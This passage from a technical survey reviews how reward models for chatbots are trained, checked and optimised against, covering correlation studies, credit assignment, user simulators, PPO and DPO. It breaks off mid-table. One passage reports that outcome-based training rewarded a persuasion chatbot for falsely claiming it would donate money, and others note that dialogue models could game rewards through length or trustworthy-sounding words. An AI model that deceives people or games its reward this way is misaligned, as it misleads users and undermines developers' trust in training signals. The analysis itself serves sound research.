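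Developers can convert scale ratings into choices by pairing two conversations that the same person rated, but they lose the size of the gap, so an 8 against a 3 and an 8 against a 7 become the same label. The user's messages would also differ between the two conversations, so the choice would not show which of two replies to the same message was better. JTransformer-Eval has scores for whole sessions and no competing replies, so predicting the score is a more direct use of the data.

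Ding and colleagues argue that annotators should rank replies rather than score them, because numerical scores for subjective qualities are too noisy and inconsistent to train on. Their experiments compare several ways of turning rankings into pairs, all with the Bradley–Terry loss, but include no model trained on scores, so they do not test this claim.

A generative reward model writes a judgement and then gives a score or chooses a reply. Ding and colleagues used GPT-5 and other language models this way. In one prompt they asked for a short explanation followed by a score from 0 to 9, and in another for brief reasoning followed by a choice between two replies. They ran each comparison twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and counted contradictory answers as a tie, because language models can favour a reply for its position. Developers can inspect the explanation, although it may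 not reflect what determined the score. Writing it also takes far more computation than producing one number, which matters when training requires many thousands of scores.

Developers can prompt a generative model to judge responses without any training labels. To train one, they need either written judgements for it to imitate, or human scores or choices that they can use to reward correct verdicts. Most rating studies collect only scores or choices because explanations take people longer to write.

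### How closely the predictions matched people's scores

Yoshida and colleagues compared four models on their test set. Two were fine-tuned reward models, one with 1.8 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The others were GPT-3.5-turbo and an instruction-tuned model that they prompted without further training. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each model's scores and the human ones, starting with the scales that the 7B model predicted best:

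| Scale | Tuned 7B | Tuned 1.8B | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Prompted, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.18 | none |
| Attentiveness | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Empathetic | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Respeak | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.25 | none |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Emotion | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Agency | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Ease | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
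| Enjoyability | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Humanness | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Topic | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Personality | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.27 | −0.06 |

Across the rating scales, GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, the 1.8B model from 0.32 to 0.55 and the 7B model from 0.76 to 0.89. Training on ratings made the most difference on Trust, which was GPT-3.5's worst scale and the best one for both tuned models. People may have interpreted the Trust question in a way that its wording does not convey, which a model could learn only from examples.

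The untuned model tended to give different conversations the same score. On Respeak and Trust it gave every conversation the same score, so the correlation is undefined. This is odd because Yoshida and colleagues calculated its scores by weighting each number from 0 to 10 by the probability that the model would generate it. For example, a conversation would score 7.4 if the model gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4. Such scores normally differ at least slightly between conversations, so rounding or a problem with the prompt may have weakened this baseline.

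The average correlation rose from 0.43 for the 1.8B model to 0.81 for the 7B model. Size may explain part of the increase, but the base models also came from different developers. Yoshida and colleagues used the 7B model as the reward in the rest of their experiment.

### Testing the high correlations

Chance alone cannot account for the advantage of the 7B model. The usual approximation for the uncertainty of a correlation *r* from *n* conversations first transforms it:

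$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(z)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With 160 conversations, the standard error of *z* is 0.08. The 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.92 for the Trust correlation and from about 0.69 to 0.82 for Personality, the lowest. The upper limit for GPT-3.5's best result is about 0.53, below both of these intervals. But many of the differences between scales, such as 0.79 for Ease and 0.82 for Emotion, are too small to interpret.

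It is unclear what the 7B model learned to predict. Given the noise ceiling derived earlier, a correlation of 0.89 requires ratings with a reliability of at least 0.79, if the model cannot predict individual raters' errors. Finch and colleagues found lower agreement than that on overall quality, even among chatbot developers. The Japanese ratings may be more reliable, but Yoshida and colleagues report no agreement figure that would show this.

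The model may instead have learned to recognise raters who give high scores, which would help only if the same people appear in both the training and the test data. Yoshida and colleagues do not say whether this is the case. Two other studies suggest that differences between raters are large enough to matter. *Rethinking Response Evaluation from Interlocutor’s Eye for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems (2024)* found that awareness of the person in the conversation was critical for an automatic evaluator to match that person's judgements. Kameyama and Komatani fitted separate weights for each evaluator to a language model's scores, which brought the predictions closer to each evaluator's ratings.

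The chatbots are another possible source of correlation. Yoshida and colleagues cite *Empirical Analysis of Training Strategies of Transformer-based Japanese Chit-chat Systems* (Sugiyama, Mizukami and colleagues, 2021) for the rating data. That study compared chatbots with different fine-tuning data and model parameters. If the 1,600 sessions come from several versions, a reward model could score well by recognising the version and predicting its average rating.

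A short calculation shows how much either shortcut could contribute. Suppose a model identifies only the group a conversation belongs to, such as its rater or chatbot version, and outputs that group's average rating *g*. The covariance between *g* and the individual ratings *h* equals the variance of *g*, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(g,h)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}}$$

If differences between groups make up a quarter of the variance in ratings, a model can reach a correlation of 0.5 without distinguishing good conversations from bad ones within a group. If they make up half, it can reach 0.71. Recognising a generous rater also doesn't help with tuning, because it raises the score of every reply the system might give that person by the same amount.

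Leakage between the training and test sets would be more serious. Neither of the two 2025 papers on the experiment reports whether the researchers kept whole sessions together when they split the data. Because the reward model's input includes the scale, each session can supply twelve examples. If the researchers split those examples at random, the training set would contain, on average, about nine other ratings from the same session as each Enjoyability test example. A model that memorised the session could then predict the missing score from the overlap between the scales. This would be a more severe form of the leak that Ultes found in the interaction-quality data.

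Even with a clean split, the correlations do not show that the model can distinguish one quality from another. The human scores are so strongly correlated with each other that a model that output people's exact Enjoyability scores as its Empathetic scores would achieve a correlation of at least about 0.8 on Empathetic, close to the 0.85 in the table. To rule this out, researchers would need to correlate each of the twelve predictions with all twelve human ratings.

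The comparison with prompting is also dated, because GPT-3.5-turbo is a 2023 model, and the tuned models had the further advantage of training on ratings from the same collection. The results support fine-tuning over prompting GPT-3.5, but we cannot infer from them how a current LLM judge would perform. A longer version appeared in 2026 in the *Transactions of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence*. In its abstract, Yoshida, Mizukami and Kawano maintain that accurate reward signals are still extremely hard to obtain by prompting, even with today's high-performing models. They name no models and report no correlations there, so it is unclear from the abstract whether they added a stronger baseline.

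### Which words affected the Trust score

In their Japanese paper, Yoshida and colleagues tested whether the reward model responds to sensible parts of a conversation. They chose the Trust scale, where the correlation with human ratings was highest, and took a list of words associated with trust from a Japanese emotion dictionary. They then estimated how much each token contributed to the predicted score, and compared the average contribution of the trust words with that of all tokens. If the model had learned something about trust, they expected the trust words to contribute more.

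They used three attribution methods. Vanilla gradients measure how the score would change if a token's vector changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. SHAP estimates the average change in the score from adding the token to different combinations of the other tokens.

| Method | Trust words | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.462 | 0.500 |
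| SHAP | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Vanilla gradients | −0.052 | 0.034 |

Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave the expected result, while vanilla gradients gave the opposite. These findings can be compatible, because vanilla gradients measure the effect of a small change in a word, while the other two methods estimate the word's whole contribution. Suppose the score depends on the strength *x* of a trust word as 4*x* − *x*². At *x* = 3 the vanilla gradient is 4 − 6 = −2, so making the word slightly stronger would lower the score. But the word has raised the score from 0 to 3 compared with leaving it out, so Integrated Gradients gives a value of 3.

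Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the model learned to give weight to words that convey trust, and expect tuning to produce replies that emphasise these words. Their evidence is modest. They give no measure of uncertainty, and the SHAP values are so small that rounding could hide most of the difference or exaggerate it. The average for all tokens also includes particles and punctuation, which probably contribute little to any score. Comparing trust words with other emotional words would better test whether the model responds to trust in particular.

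The averages also combine the user's words with the system's. A user who writes that the system seems reliable gives good evidence of trust, but a dialogue model cannot write the user's side of the conversation. If the system's own words strongly affect the score, a dialogue model could raise it by adding trustworthy-sounding words without becoming more reliable.

### General-purpose reward models in role play

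Many published reward models were trained on a broad mixture of instructions and questions, and developers might hope to use one instead of collecting their own ratings. Ding and colleagues tested how well such models judge role play, in which a chatbot speaks as a character described in a profile. Each item in their benchmark, RoleRMBench, has a profile, a conversation and two possible final replies. A reward model is correct if it gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred, so guessing would be right half the time.

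Three annotators with at least a master's degree in language processing judged each pair of replies. They kept a pair only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. An automatic filter reduced the initial 1,000 pairs to 713, and the annotators kept 172 of those. The preferred replies came from novels, films and television scripts, and a language model reworded them to match the style of generated text. The annotators' disagreement rate fell from 14.2% before this rewording to 2.8% after it. The pairs were therefore fairly easy for people to judge, and noisy labels cannot explain much of the reward models' difficulty.

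The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models, overall and in three of the seven categories. The overall figure is an average. The GPT models were prompted to act as judges, and Ding and colleagues reported the better of each model's scoring and choosing results.

| Model | Average | Narrative | Role consistency | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-20b-reward | 70.6 | 70.4 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
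| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 60.2 |
| CharacterRM | 61.1 | 59.3 | 56.3 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 47.2 | 44.4 | 39.4 | 69.5 |
| RoleRM | 88.3 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 91.5 |

The best general-purpose reward model was correct about 70% of the time, and two others averaged slightly below 50%. CharacterRM, an earlier reward model made for role play, reached only 61%, so training for role play did not guarantee good results. GPT-5 did well at judging whether a character followed instructions (82%), but overall it was no better than much smaller reward models.

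The percentages are consistent with categories of 50 to 71 pairs, or 431 in total. With that many pairs, an average near 70% has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so the order of the leading general-purpose models is uncertain. RoleRM, Ding and colleagues' own model, leads by 17.7 percentage points, which is much larger than that margin. They describe the lead as more than 24%, which is the relative gain.

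RoleRM is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Annotators ranked five candidate replies from best to worst for each of about 35,000 conversations. Ding and colleagues tried three ways of turning a ranking A > B > C > D > E into pairs. Pairing only neighbours, such as A with B and B with C, gives four pairs. Pairing the best and worst replies with all the others gives seven, and using every combination gives ten.

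Training on neighbours alone did not converge reliably, which Ding and colleagues attribute to weak signals from replies that are close in quality. Annotators are also most likely to misorder these replies, so contradictory labels may have cancelled each other out. The other two methods worked better. Accuracy became more stable when the researchers removed uncertain pairs by majority vote, and it rose further when several experts rechecked the best and worst replies in the doubtful cases. For reward models like this one, spending part of the budget on rechecking labels can help more than collecting additional pairs.

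Ding and colleagues also trained the final model on other role-play collections and on general preference data, so the reported gain cannot be attributed to any one of these steps. Some of the gain may come from similarity between the training and test data, which are separate but draw on the same four role-play collections. Preferred replies in the benchmark are reworded human writing, whereas rejected ones can be generated text. If RoleRM's training pairs had the same difference, it could have learned to recognise traces of the rewording that people do not notice. Ding and colleagues did not use RoleRM to tune a dialogue model, so they have not tested whether its accuracy leads to better conversations.

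### Checks to run before optimisation

Developers can test most of these concerns before they use a reward model for tuning. They can start by retraining it with whole sessions held out, then whole raters, then a chatbot version. A large fall in correlation in one of these tests shows what the model was relying on. For example, if the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when the raters are new, much of the original correlation probably came from recognising individual raters.

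Rating the test conversations a second time would provide the missing agreement figure and therefore the noise ceiling. For 160 sessions, this would take only 160 more questionnaires, but outside readers would have to fill them in if the original raters were the chat partners.

Simple baselines are also useful. One could predict the rating from the length of the conversation alone, and another from the user's messages alone. If the second baseline predicts ratings nearly as well as the full model, the reward depends largely on text that the dialogue model does not write. Comparing the reward model with a current LLM judge that has a few rated examples in its prompt would show whether fine-tuning is worth the effort.

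During tuning, the reward model must also compare replies to the same message, and a correlation across different sessions does not measure how well it does this. Developers can sample two replies from their own dialogue model for each of 200 conversations, ask people which is better, and count how often the reward model agrees. At 70% agreement, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. They can also edit good replies by hand to make them longer, blander or inconsistent with an earlier turn, and check that the score does not rise. A reward model that passes these tests is a reasonable candidate for use in training, although optimisation can still exploit errors that a fixed set of replies does not reveal.

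## Turning one score per conversation into feedback on each reply

Tuning adjusts a dialogue model's individual replies, but each rating covers a whole conversation. In reinforcement learning, working out how much each action contributed to a later result is called the credit assignment problem. In JTransformer-Eval, one Trust score covers a session in which the system wrote about sixteen messages. Giving every message that score would reward the dull replies in a good conversation as much as the good ones. This error would average out over enough sessions, because dull replies should be more common in poor conversations, but collecting that many human ratings would be too expensive.

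Researchers have three main ways to get feedback on each reply from conversation-level scoring. They can score the conversation up to and including one reply, split the whole conversation's score among its replies, or continue the conversation after each candidate reply and score how it turns out.

### Scoring the conversation so far

Because Yoshida and colleagues' reward model scores one reply in its context, developers can compare two replies to the same message by subtracting one prediction from the other. If the predicted Enjoyability is 6.4 after a question and 5.9 after "I see", the question scores 0.5 points higher. Both predictions cover the same earlier turns, so the quality of those turns largely cancels out.

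This method needs no extra labels or further conversation, but it assumes that the reward model can predict a session's final rating from only part of the session. A question that draws out a good story three turns later gets credit only if the model has learned that such questions tend to lead to higher ratings.

The data in this experiment fit that assumption poorly. The reward model learned from sessions of 32 turns, but Yoshida and colleagues tuned the dialogue models on JEmpathetic Dialogue, a collection of 20,000 four-turn exchanges that Japanese speakers wrote around 32 emotion words. A reply in these exchanges follows at most three turns, which give little basis for judging whether a system is consistent or worth talking to again.

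The reply's position in the conversation may also differ between training and use. Yoshida and colleagues do not say where they cut the training sessions. If each example ended with the system's last message, the reward model learned mostly from replies that closed a conversation, but then had to score replies near the start of one.

Developers can test part of this without collecting new ratings by cutting the held-out sessions after four turns, scoring the fragments and correlating those scores with the ratings of the full sessions. If the correlation is close to zero, a score after four turns barely predicts how people rate a whole session.

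### Splitting the score so that the parts add up

Another approach is to train a reward model whose scores for the single replies add up to the session's score. Let *R* be the person's rating of a session, *a*ₜ the reply at turn *t*, *s*ₜ the conversation before it and *r* the reward model's score for that reply. Training minimises the average squared difference between the rating and the sum:

$$L_{\text{sum}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(R_i-\sum_t r(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\Big)^2$$

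Suppose a session with two good questions and one dull reply scores 7, and a session with one good question and two dull replies scores 5. If each good question adds *q* to the score and each dull reply adds *d*, then 2*q* + *d* = 7 and *q* + 2*d* = 5, so *q* = 3 and *d* = 1. The method needs sessions with different mixtures of replies, because the first session alone would also fit other values, such as *q* = 3.5 and *d* = 0.

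It also assumes that contributions can be summed, which is doubtful for conversation. A joke that is welcome once may be tiresome the third time. The reward model can learn some of this because its input includes the earlier turns, but length is harder to handle. With *d* = 1, every additional dull reply raises the predicted total, so a dialogue model could increase its reward by prolonging the chat unless the reward penalises that.

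*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) used this objective in a method named GELI. The data came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations averaging 31 minutes. After each conversation, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. Summing the rewards for every turn would take too much computation for conversations this long, so the researchers estimated each sum from a random sample of turns.

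On its own, the objective gave nearly the same reward to every turn. This is a natural failure in long conversations, where an even split fits the session score well and each reply has only a small effect on it. Lee and colleagues therefore added information about single turns. A classifier judged whether the listener's facial expression was positive in response to each utterance, and the reward model also learned to predict that result (1 if positive, 0 otherwise). A weight λ between 0 and 1 balances the two objectives:

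$$L=\lambda L_{\text{sum}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{face}}$$

The finished reward model reads only text, so it can score a chatbot's replies without a camera. Lee and colleagues used it to tune Llama-2 with PPO. They then recruited 300 crowd workers, who read conversations with candidate next replies from several models and marked which replies met each of eight criteria. The table gives the percentage of replies that met four of them:

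| Reward used for tuning | Positive | Would use again | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama-2) | 26.7 | 28.0 | 24.3 | 80.3 |
| Session score only | 16.3 | 11.3 | 18.0 | 69.0 |
| Facial expression only | 25.3 | 26.0 | 19.3 | 90.0 |
| Both (GELI) | 44.3 | 41.7 | 38.0 | 80.7 |

Splitting the session score without the facial signal made the model worse than it was before tuning. Using both together did best on six of the eight criteria. GELI therefore supports splitting a session score only when some other signal indicates which turns mattered.

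Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so a repeat could give different results. The workers judged single replies, although the training target was a person's feeling about a whole conversation. The replies the CANDOR participants had actually given scored only 17.3% on "would use again", below the original Llama-2, so the workers may have been judging how well a reply reads on the page. Transcribed speech is full of fillers such as "uh huh", which are normal in conversation but look poor in writing.

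### Asking a language model to split the score

Facial expressions are available only for video, and someone has to decide how to turn them into a reward. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces that step with a prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the transcript and the session score, with instructions to distribute the score over one speaker's utterances so that the parts add up to the total. Salient utterances can get positive or negative values. A small reward model then learns to predict these values from the text, and PPO uses it to tune Llama-2.

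A second version of the prompt adds descriptions of the listener's behaviour, such as pitch, gaze and smiling. In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the other person had finished college. The transcript-only prompt gave this question a neutral or slightly positive reward, as a polite question might deserve. Adding the behavioural descriptions made the reward clearly negative, possibly because the listener seemed uncomfortable.

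The researchers tested the tuned models on CANDOR and on ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations between people. As in the GELI study, crowd workers marked which replies met each criterion:

| Reward used for tuning | CANDOR, would use again | CANDOR, sensible | ESConv, would use again | ESConv, sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama-2) | 16.3 | 94.3 | 17.1 | 92.0 |
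| GELI | 23.3 | 87.0 | 31.1 | 92.0 |
| o3-mini, transcript only | 20.0 | 93.7 | 31.1 | 83.0 |
| o3-mini, with behaviour | 21.3 | 94.7 | 39.9 | 77.0 |

On CANDOR, the prompt performed about as well as GELI's hand-built facial reward. On ESConv, the version with behavioural descriptions raised willingness to use the chatbot again from 17.1% to 39.9%, but the share of sensible replies fell by 15 percentage points, which is a poor trade-off for someone seeking support. On a third dataset, SODA, the transcript-only version scored below the original Llama-2 on several criteria, including interest and willingness to use the chatbot again. These experiments also used a single training run.

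The reward models' fit to the session scores looks much better than these results, with a mean squared error of about 24, compared with 177 for GELI and 245 for always predicting the average. But a low error does not show that the credit went to the right replies, because dividing each score equally among the turns would give an error of zero. Another measure is how much higher the rewards were for utterances that drew a positive expression than for the rest. On this measure, GELI scored 0.063, while the o3-mini versions scored 0.012 with behavioural descriptions and −0.001 without them.

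The paper also warns that small changes to the prompt can change the rewards considerably. Developers who use this method could ask people to mark the best and worst replies in a few dozen sessions and compare their choices with how the language model split the score among the replies.

### Playing the conversation forward

Instead of dividing up a finished conversation, developers can try out a reply and see what follows. They use a user simulator, a model that plays the user, to continue the conversation several times after each candidate reply. Let *x* be the conversation so far, *y* the reply, *f*₁ to *f*ₖ the sampled continuations and *R* the score of the complete conversation. The value of the reply is the average outcome:

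$$Q(x,y)\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}R(x,y,f_j)$$

If three simulated continuations after a clarifying question score 6, 8 and 7, and three after a direct answer score 5, 6 and 4, the question gets an average score of 7 and the answer 5. This gives each reply credit for its delayed effects, such as when a question saves the user from correcting a draft later. However, the simulator must react as people would, and the final score must measure something they value.

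*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used this method for document writing, coding and mathematics. Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to play a user whose goal the assistant could not see. The score for a conversation combined success at the task with a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read and write. Continuing every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so they simulated only the next few turns. In the writing task, rewards based on one to three further turns worked better than rewards for the immediate reply.

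Wu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B with PPO and DPO, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask more questions. They report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance in simulated conversations, but the absolute gains were small. For the version that generated new DPO pairs during training, accuracy in mathematics rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the score for word overlap with the target document in the writing task rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The interactivity rating in the writing task rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but interactivity was part of the training reward.

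Wu and colleagues' user study provides stronger evidence because it used people instead of a simulator. In the study, 201 crowd workers wrote documents with the help of an unnamed assistant. The tuned model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%.

In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) applied look-ahead to emotional support and to persuading people to give to charity. They fine-tuned one simulator on 5,000 support conversations that GPT-4 wrote in imitation of professional counsellors, and another on 1,017 conversations in which people tried to persuade each other to donate.

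Wang and colleagues used a tree search in which the dialogue model proposes three replies at each turn, the simulated user answers each one, and the search continues from the most promising branches. A support conversation scores 1 if the simulated user has expressed all their negative thoughts and feelings by the end, and 0 otherwise. A persuasion conversation's score is the promised donation divided by the $2 maximum. The search passes these scores back up the tree, so a reply gets a high value if many of the branches after it end with high scores. They then trained the dialogue model with DPO on pairs of high-value and low-value replies to the same message.

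In new conversations with the simulator, the support model met the engagement criterion in 103 of 128 cases, up from 82 before tuning. The average promised donation rose from $0.58 to $1.29. These gains are large, but the evaluation used the same simulators that had guided the training.

The human evaluations were small and covered only the support model. Three research assistants preferred the tuned version. Five other participants used both versions for a week, which produced 19 valid conversations. They rated the tuned model 7.4 out of 10 for supportiveness on average and the original 7.0, a difference too small to interpret with so few conversations.

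One training pair for the persuasion model also shows a risk of rewarding only the outcome. In the preferred reply, the chatbot says it will probably donate $2 and asks whether the user would do the same. People in the original data may have written this honestly, but a chatbot has no money to give, so the training favoured a false statement because it led to a larger promised donation.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

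In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (October 2025) tested whether simulated users can replace people in comparisons of assistants. First, 107 crowd workers held and rated 909 conversations with nine language models, using them for mathematics tutoring or document writing. Simulated users then worked on the same tasks with the same assistants, and GPT-4o rated the results.

With a basic prompt that asked for reasoning before each message, the simulated students wrote about 90 words per message, while real students wrote 16. Dou and colleagues improved the simulator with profiles of individual users, describing traits such as message length and how readily someone asked for clarification. This raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. A simulated tutoring conversation cost $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a real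 one.

These correlations are calculated from 27 group averages per task, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, rather than from single conversations. With 27 points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.89. In the writing task, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak ones, so recognising those two may account for much of the agreement. The profiles also came from real conversations on the same tasks, which a team testing a new product may not have.

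Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, directly compared the behaviour of simulated and real users. Their framework, realsim, uses about 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas, including health, job applications and song writing. Seven simulators attempted the same tasks, and the researchers compared their messages with those of the real users on eight dimensions, such as feedback, emotion, length and errors.

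Most of the simulated users were easier to talk to than real people. They gave more positive feedback, expressed joy more often and disclosed more about themselves. They also wrote more. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in CollabLLM, wrote 418 when told only to act as a human user. The newer GPT-5.2 wrote even more, 2,102 words, when given a persona suited to the task.

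Liu and colleagues measured how far each simulator's mix of feedback differed from that of real users. The difference was 45% for GPT-4o-mini, meaning that nearly half of its feedback would have to move to other categories to match the real users' mix. The difference was 7% for UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, but the comparison favours UserLM because some of the real conversations came from the collection it was trained on. UserLM also had faults, such as writing too little and leaving out personal details that real job applicants mention.

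Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real people. Liu and colleagues warn that tests with simulated users may therefore overestimate how well a chatbot works. A dialogue model trained with them would also get little practice with people who answer in three words, leave out the context or complain.

Better training may make simulators more lifelike. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, rewarded a simulator when a language model could not tell its message from the real user's. When people chose which of two chat messages a real user had written, they picked the simulator's 57% of the time. But a version trained only to imitate users' messages had already reached 49%, about what guessing would produce. Judging single messages therefore seems to be a weak test, since a simulator could pass it and still be unrealistically patient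 over a whole conversation.

### Testing simulator-trained assistants on people

The best test of a training simulator is whether people prefer the assistant trained with it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. At the end of each simulated conversation, two language models scored how well the assistant had served the user's goal.

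In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Training had raised its reward but produced no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%, with a margin of 3.8 points.

Suh and colleagues also tested the two assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests in which language models judge the answers. The assistants won 55.4% and 68.4% of comparisons with the original. Their ranking was the same as in the human evaluation, but the gains were larger. Prompts that made the role-playing simulator more realistic raised its assistant's win rate to 61.3%. Using larger models to play the user added little, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%.

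These findings are compatible with the CollabLLM user study, in which training with a role-playing simulator helped people. Wu and colleagues trained for specific tasks and compared the results with a known solution or target document, while Suh and colleagues trained for open-ended conversation, in which success depends more on how the user behaves. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and role play, and was not significant in mathematics or coding.

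They also found a cheaper check that developers can run before recruiting people, which is to test a tuned assistant with a different user simulator. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with role-playing ones. If an assistant's gains disappear in this test, it has probably adapted to the quirks of the simulator it was trained with.

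## Optimising the dialogue model against the reward model

Once a reward model can score single replies, developers can use it to change what the dialogue model writes. Tuning usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The coefficient β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify each nat of divergence. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the penalty keeps replies close to those the reward model was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety, since the model could otherwise produce only a few high-scoring replies.

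The objective has an exact solution, in which Z(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model is equally likely to reply with a question that scores 6.4 or with "I see", which scores 5.9. With β = 0.5, the question becomes e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as "I see", so the tuned model asks it 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ratio is e⁵ ≈ 148, and the tuned model asks the question 99% of the time. If people would like the two replies equally and the half-point gap is an error in the reward model, a small β makes the tuned model ask the question almost every time because of that error.

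Developers usually set β by trial and error. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports poor human ratings at coefficients of 0 and 2, and the best ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 and lowered it to 0.0325 for larger reward models, which worked better with a weaker penalty. These values do not carry over to a reward with a different scale, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

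### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n needs no training, because it only selects among *n* sampled replies. Developers can change *n* or replace the reward model at any time, but every answer requires generating and scoring *n* replies.

The gains shrink quickly as *n* grows. If the scores of a model's replies to one message follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 only 2.51. Best-of-n has no β, but *n* limits how far the output can move. A reply that outscores a share *u* of the model's replies becomes *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ times as probable. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected replies gives

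$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.40 nats for *n* = 10 and 3.62 for *n* = 100. If some replies have the same score, the divergence is smaller.

Developers can also do the selection once, during training, by teaching a model to imitate the highest-scoring replies. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this for Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each message in a sample of recent traffic, they picked a suitable model from a pool, generated *k* replies and kept the highest-scoring one if it passed a fixed threshold. They then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on these replies. The pool included models with 405 billion parameters, which Meta did not deploy because the smaller ones run more efficiently.

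### Proximal policy optimisation

PPO changes the dialogue model itself, using the reward model's scores for replies it writes during training. In the standard set-up, which *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes, the episode ends once a reply has its score, so nobody answers it. PPO applies the KL penalty token by token, and the total reward for the reply is

$$r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

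If a reply scores 6.4 and tuning has made it about 20 (e³) times as probable as before, a penalty with β = 0.1 reduces its reward to 6.1.

One reward has to guide the choice of every token in the reply. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model, to estimate from each point in the reply how much reward will follow. If the outcome is better than the estimate, the tokens that led to it get a positive advantage *A*ₜ, and training makes them more probable. Tokens with a negative advantage become less probable. To keep each change small, PPO maximises

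$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where ρₜ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. With ε = 0.2, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further benefit in that round. The dialogue model then writes new replies, and the cycle repeats.

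PPO usually needs four large models in memory: the dialogue model, a frozen copy of it from before PPO training, the reward model and the value model. A newer variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), removes the value model. It generates several replies to the same message and calculates each reply's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average.

### Direct preference optimisation

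Rafailov and colleagues avoided both the sampling and the separate reward model by solving the equation for the best model π* for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Calculating Z(*x*) would require a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two replies' rewards, and Z(*x*) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the dialogue model π in place of π* gives a loss that depends only on its own probabilities and the original model's. With *y*⁺ for the preferred reply and *y*⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is

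$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Take one invented pair partway through training, with β = 0.1:

| | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
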